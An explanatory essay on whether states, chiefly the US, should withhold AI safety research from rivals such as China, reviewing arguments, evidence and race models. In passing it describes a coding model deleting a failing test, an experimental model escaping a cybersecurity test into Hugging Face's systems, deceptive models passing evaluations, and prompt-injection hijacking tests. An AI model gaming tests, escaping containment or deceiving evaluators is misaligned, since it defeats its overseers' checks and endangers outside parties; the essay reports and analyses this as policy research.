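# Whether to Keep AI Safety Research Secret from Rival States

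## What would be kept secret, and from whom

Governments and companies that build artificial intelligence also pay for research on making it safe, and some of that research would be useful to a rival state. People in AI governance disagree about whether to publish it, share it with a chosen few, or keep it secret. Some want to withhold it because they think safety methods speed up a rival's progress or make its systems fit to deploy. Others think an accident with a rival's AI would harm everyone, so they would share the methods that prevent accidents even with an adversary. In practice, the dispute is mostly about the United States and China.

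### Alignment research and safety research

Developers train the models behind today's chatbots rather than writing them line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers score well on a very large set of examples. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. But developers cannot tell from reading the weights what the model will do in a situation that is new to it.

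Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and on checking that it does. For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair a faulty program, and the model might delete the test that exposed the fault. Training may have rewarded the model only for stopping the test from failing, but the programmer wanted the program fixed. This is a nuisance in a coding assistant, but the larger worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

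Safety research includes alignment research, but also covers testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring systems in use, and verifying claims about them, such as how much computing power went into training one. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of research priorities, the chapter on risk assessment alone has separate sections on testing systems, loss of control, and how to run the tests securely.

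Both terms contrast with capability, which is what a system can do, safely or not. The distinction is imperfect because some safety work also makes a model more capable, a side effect researchers call a capability externality.

### What there is to withhold

"Safety research" covers at least five things that someone could keep secret, and a state that guards one might willingly share another.

Training methods are the most obvious candidates for secrecy, and the best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The idea is public, but a company can still keep secret what it asked the raters to look for, how it handled their disagreements,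 and what it tried that failed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique with a capability externality, meaning that it also makes models more capable.

Secrecy could also cover tests for dangerous abilities and for the safeguards around them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines American and Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test in which a model from the Beijing company Z.ai was given a set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI published this result but not the questions.

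Tools for inspecting and monitoring models are a separate category. A simple example is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it runs and estimates something about its state, such as whether it has classified a request as harmful. Other tools check claims from the outside. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a method that takes a model and a dataset and confirms or refutes that the developer trained the model on that dataset. They distinguish this kind of verification, which tests an existing claim, from evaluation, which is meant to produce new information about a system. The distinction matters for secrecy because a verification tool need not reveal much beyond a yes or no, although inspectors who visit a data center may see more of its hardware and security than their hosts would like.

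A developer can also hide a model's failure. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). That failure was hard to conceal because it had an outside victim, but if a similar one stayed inside a company's own test environment, only the company's staff would know about it.

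Finally, the fact that a problem is unsolved could be kept secret, though much of this information is already public. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as the legal blog Inside Privacy summarizes it, concludes that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. Bucknall and colleagues call existing methods for formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) inadequate for language models. A company or a government could still hide that its own best system has a flaw nobody there knows how to fix.

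Some of these secrets leak more easily than others. A researcher can reveal that a method doesn't work in one sentence at a conference dinner. A training recipe is harder to pass on, because part of it is usually tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down in full and which people pick up by working together. Test questions are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has them.

### Degrees of secrecy

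Between telling everyone and telling no one there are several stops.

- Open publication. The authors put a paper, a piece of software or a set of weights where anyone can get it, the rival included. The British government's AI institute did this with Inspect, a software package for running tests on AI models, and CAISI used Inspect to rebuild a public hacking test for its own study.
- Delayed or redacted publication. The authors wait, or leave something out. CAISI's published score with unpublished biology questions is a redaction. Delay is the usual custom with software flaws, where the finder tells the maker first and the public once a fix is ready.
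- Sharing among companies or allies. The British institute and CAISI tested a Chinese model together in July 2026, as they describe in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Partners in a joint test can show each other methods that neither would publish.
- Trade secrecy. A company tells its staff and binds them by contract. The leading American developers treat the details and code of their strongest models this way, as Hall notes.
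- State classification. A government restricts the work to people with a security clearance and punishes disclosure as a crime. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are the likeliest part of safety research to end up here. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, the examiner has to know the correct answer, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that such tests involve sensitive national-security information.

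Export control is hard to place on this list because it leaves the research with its owner but can forbid the owner to share it with particular countries or people. Bucknall and colleagues say that academics may have to consult the US Commerce Control List, which covers encryption software among other things, before they work with researchers in a rival state.

The same piece of work can also be partly shared and partly secret. Every company has to keep confidential how it guards its model weights, but Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still develop common standards for guarding them, much as countries share cryptographic standards while keeping their own implementations private.

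Partial release is difficult because the published part can reveal the part held back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a case that the research group found in October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The fixes showed where the flaws were, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It is less clear whether a published remedy for a flaw in an AI model would expose the flaw as readily, but anyone planning a redacted safety paper has to consider the same problem.

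### Three reasons for one locked door

When a company refuses to release the weights of its best model, customers have to pay the company for access because they cannot run the model themselves. Criminals cannot strip out the safeguards, which anyone can do with a downloaded model, and a rival state does not get the model. The company may care about only one of these effects, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone.

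Who gets access is a better clue to the purpose of the secrecy. A developer protecting its profits withholds research from domestic competitors as well as Chinese ones. If the aim is to prevent criminal misuse, the developer can share the research with vetted researchers in any country. If the aim is to keep it from a rival state, the developer shares it with domestic competitors and allies but excludes the rival's scientists, even those nobody suspects of crime.

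Restrictions meant to prevent criminal misuse already block people they were not meant for. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's model, it first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analyzing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Hall also quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that some providers give special access to researchers working on defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

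Examiners also like to keep some test questions secret from developers, because a test stops working once developers can train on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, using its own unreleased software test, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked questions could explain such a gap, but the tests also differed in other ways.

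A firm can favor denying a rival state AI capabilities while opposing, or at least without asking for, limits on sharing safety knowledge. In a policy paper, Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it wants the US government to tighten controls on the advanced chips that reach Chinese laboratories. It also wants to stop those laboratories from distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the same paper, it supports engaging with AI experts in China on safety and governance.

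A rival state also contains many possible readers, in its government, army, companies and universities, and a paper that reaches one of these can reach the rest. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments cooperate much less than their researchers do.

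### Where the United States and China stand

The United States leads in AI and China follows some months behind. How many months depends on what one measures.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China is therefore ahead in open-weight models. Its models are also widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

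Other estimates of the gap are wider. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

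Raschka's figure is the newest of these and the most favorable to China, but it rests on a single index and on release dates. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than any of these numbers. "Three to nine months" is probably as precise as the public evidence allows.

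The gap in computing power is much greater. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Freedom Frequency gives a smaller gap for the two countries as a whole, about seven to one. These figures are compatible because the first compares individual sites, the second chipmakers and the third countries.

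None of this measures who is ahead in safety, and a lag in capability need not mean an equal lag in safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide hostile instructions in the emails or documents that a model reads for a user, and none succeeded. Against attacks generated by CAISI's own system, the model did better than other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly criminal purpose.

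## The reasons given for withholding and for sharing

If Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest, American laboratories probably know things that would make Chinese AI safer. Suppose one of them builds a better detector of deceptive answers, a probe that flags an answer when it conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. The new probe catches nine in ten deceptive answers, while the best public tool catches half. If the laboratory published the probe, developers in Beijing could be using it within weeks.

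This detector is imaginary, but the arguments about what to do with such methods are real.

### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping safety methods from a rival has no single author. Its parts come from people with different worries, some of whom would reject the whole. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A state with a secure lead in AI can slow down and spend time on safety. A state in a close race cannot.
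2. Safety methods often make a system more capable as well, so a rival that gets them catches up.
3. A rival that cannot control its systems will be slower to deploy them, and safety methods would remove that obstacle.
4. A repressive government can do more harm with an AI that obeys than with one that doesn't.

So the leader should keep its safety methods to itself, at least while the race is open.

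### Aschenbrenner and the protected lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the early case for protecting a lead. He released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript, on 4 June 2024. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, as soon as 2027. He expected superintelligence, which would far exceed any human, to follow and give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

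In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner argued for protecting both model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas behind a training run. He thought protecting the secrets was more urgent. He estimated that keeping them could be worth as much to the United States as ten to a hundred times more computing power, while export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks, security clearances, and all research staff working in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified work. He thought the United States would be better off even if this slowed its research by a tenth, because otherwise China would steal the results.

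He does not specifically call for hiding alignment methods. But alignment researchers work on the same models in the same buildings as other researchers, so a rule that puts all research staff in sealed rooms would cover their work too.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly for safety. He writes that a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computers from building stronger AI to alignment research, neither of which it could do with a two-month lead. He has little hope for a treaty in a close race, because whoever broke it could win within months. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead first and then offer China a deal, in which China accepts safety rules and limits on proliferation in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.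 He foresees some sharing with China, but only after the United States has effectively won.

Much of what he asked for has not happened. He warned that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. It is hard for outsiders to check whether they did. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. On public measures they are three to nine months ahead, despite having far more computing power than their Chinese competitors. A leak would explain this, but Chinese laboratories may also have found the methods themselves or learned from the outputs of American models. Guarding the American laboratories would not have prevented either.

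US policy has moved partly toward his position. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration has since announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. They see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

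They also doubt that Washington would use a lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that it would want a safety regime once it was ahead, but they find that the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. One could answer that without a lead, the government wouldn't even have the option of slowing down for safety. But a national lead is held by individual companies, which also compete with each other. A company that is six months ahead of China but three weeks ahead of a domestic competitor can't pause for six months without falling behind that competitor.

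*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that to succeed, an American national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep control of its systems, turn its advantage into a decisive one and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and a bad permanent outcome as high on this path, and only the risk of misuse as low. They would rather build the means to halt AI development everywhere.

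The best argument for an American lead may be that it could be large. *How Good Would a CCP Dominated AI Future Be*, a forum post on what would follow if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) won, notes that the United States is ahead now. If China overtook it, the Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would race recklessly. The post also reports an impression that far fewer people in China deeply understand the risk from misaligned superintelligence, but grants that this is partly because the West leads in AI research generally.

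### A stronger rival, or one readier to deploy

The second and third premises are easy to confuse. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish several concerns a government might have about joint safety research. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, which matters to a state that wants to be the only one to benefit. It could help the state that is behind more than the one that is ahead. Or it could make a system more suitable for deployment without making it more capable.

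This last worry is the serious one for the detector. The detector doesn't help anyone train a larger model, but a developer could use it during training to penalize every answer it flags. If this worked, the model would become more truthful, and banks and armies would be more willing to use it. Otherwise, the model would learn to deceive in ways the detector misses.

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) argues that the United States cannot truly win until it can guarantee that its AI will loyally pursue American goals. If that is right, the same holds for China, and a working alignment method is a strategic asset.

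But a rival might not hold back a system it couldn't control. Rendall and colleagues think that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a careless state might get there first. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Unsolved safety problems would then put everyone else at risk without slowing the rival down.

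Against this, military commanders don't want weapons they can't control. But a state may hold back a system that fails its tests and still deploy one that passes them and fails later. A deceptive model is dangerous because it passes the tests. The detector would show Chinese developers a fault they hadn't seen, and might well make them wait, whereas a method that cured the deception would let them go ahead. The fear of speeding up a rival's deployment is therefore a much better reason to withhold methods for curing deception than methods for detecting it.

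### An obedient AI in the hands of a repressive government

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that favors sharing, lists three ways in which needing people has limited every dictator so far. Dictators have needed workers to produce wealth, enforcers who might refuse an order, and more watchers than they could trust. AI could remove all three limits. Aschenbrenner describes a possible result in which robotic police and soldiers are programmed for perfect obedience, AI systems check each citizen for dissent, and the ruler no longer has to fear a coup or an uprising. Unlike past dictatorships, such a regime might never end.

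Such a government needs alignment in the narrow sense of getting an AI to do what its owner wants. A security ministry could use the detector to check whether the model that screens citizens' messages reports everything it finds.

People who favor sharing can reply that an AI catastrophe may be worse than a rival's dominance. Physicists once considered whether the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere, and one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Cold War hawks had the opposite slogan, "Better dead than Red". People with these two attitudes can agree on every fact and still favor different policies. *How Good Would a CCP Dominated AI Future Be* falls between them. It tentatively estimates that people in a future under the Chinese Communist Party would have fairly high welfare, but that the world would miss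 most of the value it could have had, partly because so much moral innovation has come from the West.

Aschenbrenner objects to the party because he wants to preserve the competition and error correction through which societies find out what the right values are. He says he doesn't know what those values are, so his objection doesn't depend on the party having the wrong ones.

That reason applies to Washington too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country and make a coup much easier. Rushing to build it in secret would leave the public and its representatives little chance to set limits. Keeping the methods in a closed American program therefore doesn't remove the danger of permanent tyranny, although this doesn't make it any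 safer to hand an obedient AI to Beijing.

The danger of sharing also depends on the method. Knowing how to make a model follow its operator's orders helps a tyrant directly, while a test for whether a model can help make a pathogen hardly helps him.

### The argument for sharing

The clearest arguments for sharing safety research come from Rendall and colleagues and from *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*. Some of the reasoning also comes from Katzke and Futerman, who write about racing in general and do not discuss whether to share safety methods.

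1. If a rival loses control of a powerful AI, everyone suffers.
2. A rival that has a working safety method is likely to use it, and is then less likely to lose control.
3. Methods improve when outsiders test them.
4. Secrecy makes a rival suspicious and speeds up the race.
5. Researchers leave programs that do not let them publish.

So the leader should share its safety methods, even with an adversary.

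Rendall and colleagues write that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). One objection is that most AI accidents are local, so Americans need not care if, for example, a Chinese bank's model loses money. Katzke and Futerman have a good answer for anyone who wants to race because they expect superintelligence to overwhelm the armies of great powers. A system that can do that under control can also do it out of control, and it would not stop at a border. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. Someone who expects weaker AI has less reason to fear a foreign accident, but also less reason to guard a lead closely.

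Rendall and colleagues argue that if one state finds a solution to alignment and shares it, the others are likely to adopt it. They see this as a helpful counterpart to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors decides for all because each can take a dangerous step alone. As a precedent for sharing, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

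This is in tension with their claim that unsafe development is faster. A state in a hurry will adopt a safety method that adds little expense or delay, and skip one that delays it by three months. If the detector added only 1% to the cost of running a model, as it might, most developers would presumably use it. They would be less willing to use a method that required them to retrain the model from the beginning. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in alignment could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. A version of this problem appears in formal models of races as risk compensation.

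Outside testing can show the inventor flaws that its own tests missed. Suppose the laboratory tried its detector on its own models, mostly in English, and Chinese developers then find that it misses half the deceptive answers given in Chinese, or that it stops working on tasks that run for several hours. If they publish this, the Americans learn that their tool is worse than they thought. But a rival could keep the finding to itself, or use its knowledge of the detector to train models that get past it. Such training would matter a good deal if the United States ever wanted to inspect Chinese models with the same tool. The United States could publish the method and hold back the test questions, although a developer could still train models to evade the method.

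Secrecy also hurts researchers on the leader's own side. Alignment researchers outside a closed project cannot see how its newest systems work, so they study older ones, and their results may not apply to the newer systems.

### Suspicion and the speed of the race

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice to race as a trust dilemma. Two states can each hold back from building superintelligence or race for it. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state then does best by making the same choice as the other. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, contrary to the text.)

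Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9. With these numbers a state needs only a little trust, so a small gesture could matter, and imperfect inspections might be enough.

The numbers are illustrative, and most of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the one given to the lone racer. He thinks the temptation to break an agreement and race ahead would be too great, which amounts to setting that number above 10. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and trust doesn't help. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the lone racer still risks losing control, provoking an attack and wrecking its own democracy.

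They also think secrecy is risky whether or not it works. If spies can get into an American project, China keeps up with it, but if they can't, China may see the project as a threat to its survival that it can neither match nor measure, and may attack. A project of this size would be hard to hide anyway, because its data centers are visible by satellite.

Rendall and colleagues think publishing a safety method would signal cooperative intentions and a wish to avoid a race. The signal is weak, since Beijing could not tell from a published detector what else its developer was working on. An article in Lawfare raises the same difficulty about sharing whole models, since a country that promised to share its best one could develop a better one in secret and hand over the inferior version. The article's solution, which goes about as far as any argument for sharing, is a joint American and Chinese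 laboratory that stays ahead of both countries' own efforts.

*Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes talk of a race, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner thinks he is only describing. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if Washington keeps announcing a race. Aschenbrenner fears a close race as much as they do, but he concludes that the United States should get so far ahead that the race is no longer close.

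There is some support both for and against the claim that researchers would leave. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who expected government restrictions on publishing to lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman add that heavy security could put off the best people. But Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give away their ideas in an hour's conversation. These firms don't seem to be short of applicants, though they pay extremely well, and a safety researcher may care more than a trader about being able to publish.

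### Does sharing alignment methods cost nothing?

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes the boldest claim for sharing, that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically". Its example is a better method for detecting deceptive outputs. The post argues that classifying the method would give the United States a temporary safety edge but leave its adversaries with less safe systems, while publishing it would make those systems safer and preserve the American lead in capability. It compares publishing to giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

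The claim that sharing safety research has no downside is too strong. The post itself says that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. It suggests leaving out the details that help capability, and says a small downside is acceptable where that can't be done.

The post also says that alignment methods don't help anyone win wars or build better products. The claim about products is hard to believe, because customers pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't mislead them. In war, a commander can give more work to a drone that stays within its orders. The post's own warning about dictators also suggests that alignment has military uses, since a ruler can replace soldiers who might refuse an order with machines only if the machines can be trusted to carry it out.

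Withholding a method also lets a government trade it in a negotiation. The United States might offer China the detector in return for accepting inspections, but China would have no reason to trade for it if it were already online.

What a country loses and gains by publishing a safety method depends on how soon a rival would have found it anyway. If Chinese researchers would have built the same detector in four months, publishing it gives up four months of advantage and makes Chinese AI somewhat safer for those four months. If they would have built it in two weeks, it matters little whether the method is published or withheld.

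A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Publishing monitoring tools, evaluation benchmarks and reports of how models failed probably does little strategic harm, and these are the post's examples of work that is mostly about alignment. The detector belongs in this group, as long as nobody finds a way to turn it into a good training signal.

According to the post, governments are unlikely to share alignment methods willingly, so it proposes laws requiring them to share, an independent body to decide what counts as an alignment method, and international inspections. Democracies could pass such laws for themselves but not for China. The argument for sharing to help keep a rival from losing control of its AI still holds, because a safer rival is worth having even if it shares nothing in return. But the argument that openness would restrain authoritarian states fails, because those states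 could read everything and disclose nothing.

### Keeping ideas among trusted researchers

Some alignment researchers want secrecy regardless of any rivalry with China, because they think almost any insight into how AI works will speed up the people building stronger systems, wherever they are. Far more people and money go into capability research than into alignment. Alignment is also the harder problem, and more of its steps have to be done in sequence, so it gains less from a general speedup. On this view, alignment needs to be finished first, and an idea that helps both kinds of research equally still does harm.

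They would therefore share the detector privately with careful colleagues of any nationality and keep it from both OpenAI and the Chinese government. Some would treat most research on reading a model's internals the same way. They also distinguish making a model helpful today from making one that would stay safe if it became far more capable, and they fear that progress on the first mostly makes AI more profitable.

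Other alignment researchers have objected that this overrates ideas. Useful capability ideas are rare, and developers ignore most of the ones they hear because so few turn out to work. Laboratories most want to know which ideas hold up in large experiments, and outsiders rarely know that. Secrecy also hurts the people who practice it, because they can't check each other's work, and someone who is afraid to test an idea may go on believing it is better than it is. There are few established ways to share research privately, so in practice the advice often means telling nobody.

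### Sharing some things and not others

Most policy proposals fall between these positions. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that talks with China could cover the systems for governing AI models without needing to go deeply into core technical information about capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical work and judge two less risky to share: verification, and common protocols, which mostly consist of what everyone already knows. They consider the other two, shared infrastructure and joint evaluations, harder but not hopeless. They also warn that a partner could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built verification tool and then fake compliance, and they suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. Others, such as the AI Futures Project in its Plan A of July 2026, would center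 an agreement on limits to development itself.

The detector is hard to categorize because a laboratory can use it to evaluate whether its own model deceives people, and an inspector can use it to verify a claim that the model doesn't.

### The questions of fact

People disagree partly because their values differ, especially over whether permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on six questions that evidence could help answer.

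- Does the method raise capability? RLHF did. The detector probably does so only a little, mainly by making products more dependable. The more a method helps capability, the stronger the case for withholding it.
- Can the leader keep the secret? Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that a government could vet and watch them. Katzke and Futerman reply that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. War on the Rocks describes an attack that reconstructs the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of its hardware. If the secret will leak anyway, withholding mostly slows down honest readers.
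- Would the rival find the method anyway? Chinese researchers already build probes of their own, and the news that a much better one exists would tell them that the search was worth the trouble.
- Would the rival adopt it? If a method is expensive or slows a release, a state in a hurry may leave it on the shelf. Sharing then does little good, although it may do little harm either.
- Would the rival then take more risk? A ministry that trusts the detector might connect a model to a power grid that it would otherwise have kept offline. The one deceptive answer in ten that still gets through could then do more damage than all the answers it used to catch.
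- Would the leader spend its lead on safety? Withholding the detector might keep an American laboratory a month further ahead. If it uses the month to fix what the detector found, the secrecy has bought some safety, and if it uses the month to release the next model sooner, Chinese users have gone without the detector for nothing.

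## What models and war games of a race say about shared safety knowledge

Nobody has directly observed whether a rival state would use a safety method if it had one, or whether it would then take more risk. Game theorists have tried to work out the answers from assumptions about what states want, and other researchers have watched people act out the race in war games.

In these exercises, states can reveal how capable their systems are or share a method that makes systems safer. Most of the formal models deal with revealing capabilities, and their results don't apply to sharing safety methods. One publication can do both. For example, a laboratory that publishes a way to catch a model sabotaging its own tests also tells its rivals that it has a model capable of such sabotage.

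### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

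A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its competitors. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster. The limit μ reflects how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions, so when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skipping them.

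Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own, and they do this under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 1 | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
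| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. A team that sees a competitor right behind it knows that a little less caution might be enough to win. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the middle column but better in the last one, where the teams dislike each other less. The paper therefore suggests that teams share more about their capabilities when enmity and μ are low and keep the information secret when they are high, though it warns in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

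The model doesn't include safety methods, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a new alignment method halves how much safety slows a team down, so that a full unit of safety takes only half a point off the score. If both teams have the method, the effect is the same as doubling μ, and the race moves from the first column of the table to the second, where the chance of disaster is lower in every row.

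Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.8, and both sides know this. In the original model, the leader's safety level is then the gap divided by enmity, or 0.25. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The leader's level rises to 0.5 if both teams have the method, and to about 0.67 if only the leader has it, because the laggard would have to give up more safety to get past. (These figures are an extension of the model and do not appear in the paper.) The method therefore helps either way, but somewhat more if the leader keeps it, which is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's case for a protected lead.

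But this result assumes that the highest score always wins, so the laggard never deploys anything and its carelessness does no harm. The model also leaves out how exclusive access to safety knowledge might affect the leader's urgency. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two players deciding when to launch, suggests in a preliminary extension that a side that has invested more in safety than the other gains an extra reason to win, which the paper calls a saviour premium. A state that withholds its safety methods would preserve that difference, and might rush because it believes, correctly, that its rival's AI would be more dangerous.

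### Letting the weaker state win sometimes

In real research the stronger team can lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put this into the model with two states in place of teams. The first state's expected payoff is

*u*₁ = *s*₁ · *P*₁ + (1 − *η*) · *s*₂ · *P*₂

- *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the safety levels the two states choose, from 0 to 1. As before, each is also the chance that the state's technology works without disaster if that state wins.
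- *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two states' chances of winning the race.
- *η* (eta) is enmity, from just above 0 up to 1.

A disaster is worth 0, so it has no term of its own.

The chance of winning depends on performance, *k*, which is a state's capability minus its safety level:

*P*₁ = exp(*m* · *k*₁) / [exp(*m* · *k*₁) + exp(*m* · *k*₂)]

Here exp(…) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power in the brackets, and *m* is decisiveness. This logistic function turns any difference in performance into a probability of winning. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever the states do. If the first state's performance is 0.2 higher than the second's, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10.

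Under the payoff formula, the greater a leader's enmity toward its rival, the less it gains from sharing safety knowledge. Suppose a leader with a safety level of 0.8 wins 70% of the time against a rival with a safety level of 0.6, and enmity is 0.9. The leader's payoff is 0.56 from its own safe victories plus 0.018 from the rival's. Making the rival perfectly safe, without changing the leader's own safety or chance of winning, would raise that payoff by only 0.012. At an enmity of 0.2, it would raise the payoff by 0.096, eight times as much. A state that finds its rival's safe victory nearly as bad as a catastrophe therefore has little reason to prevent the rival's catastrophes. The rest of the world has ample reason to prevent them, which is one reason to be careful about treating a government's interest as the general interest in this debate.

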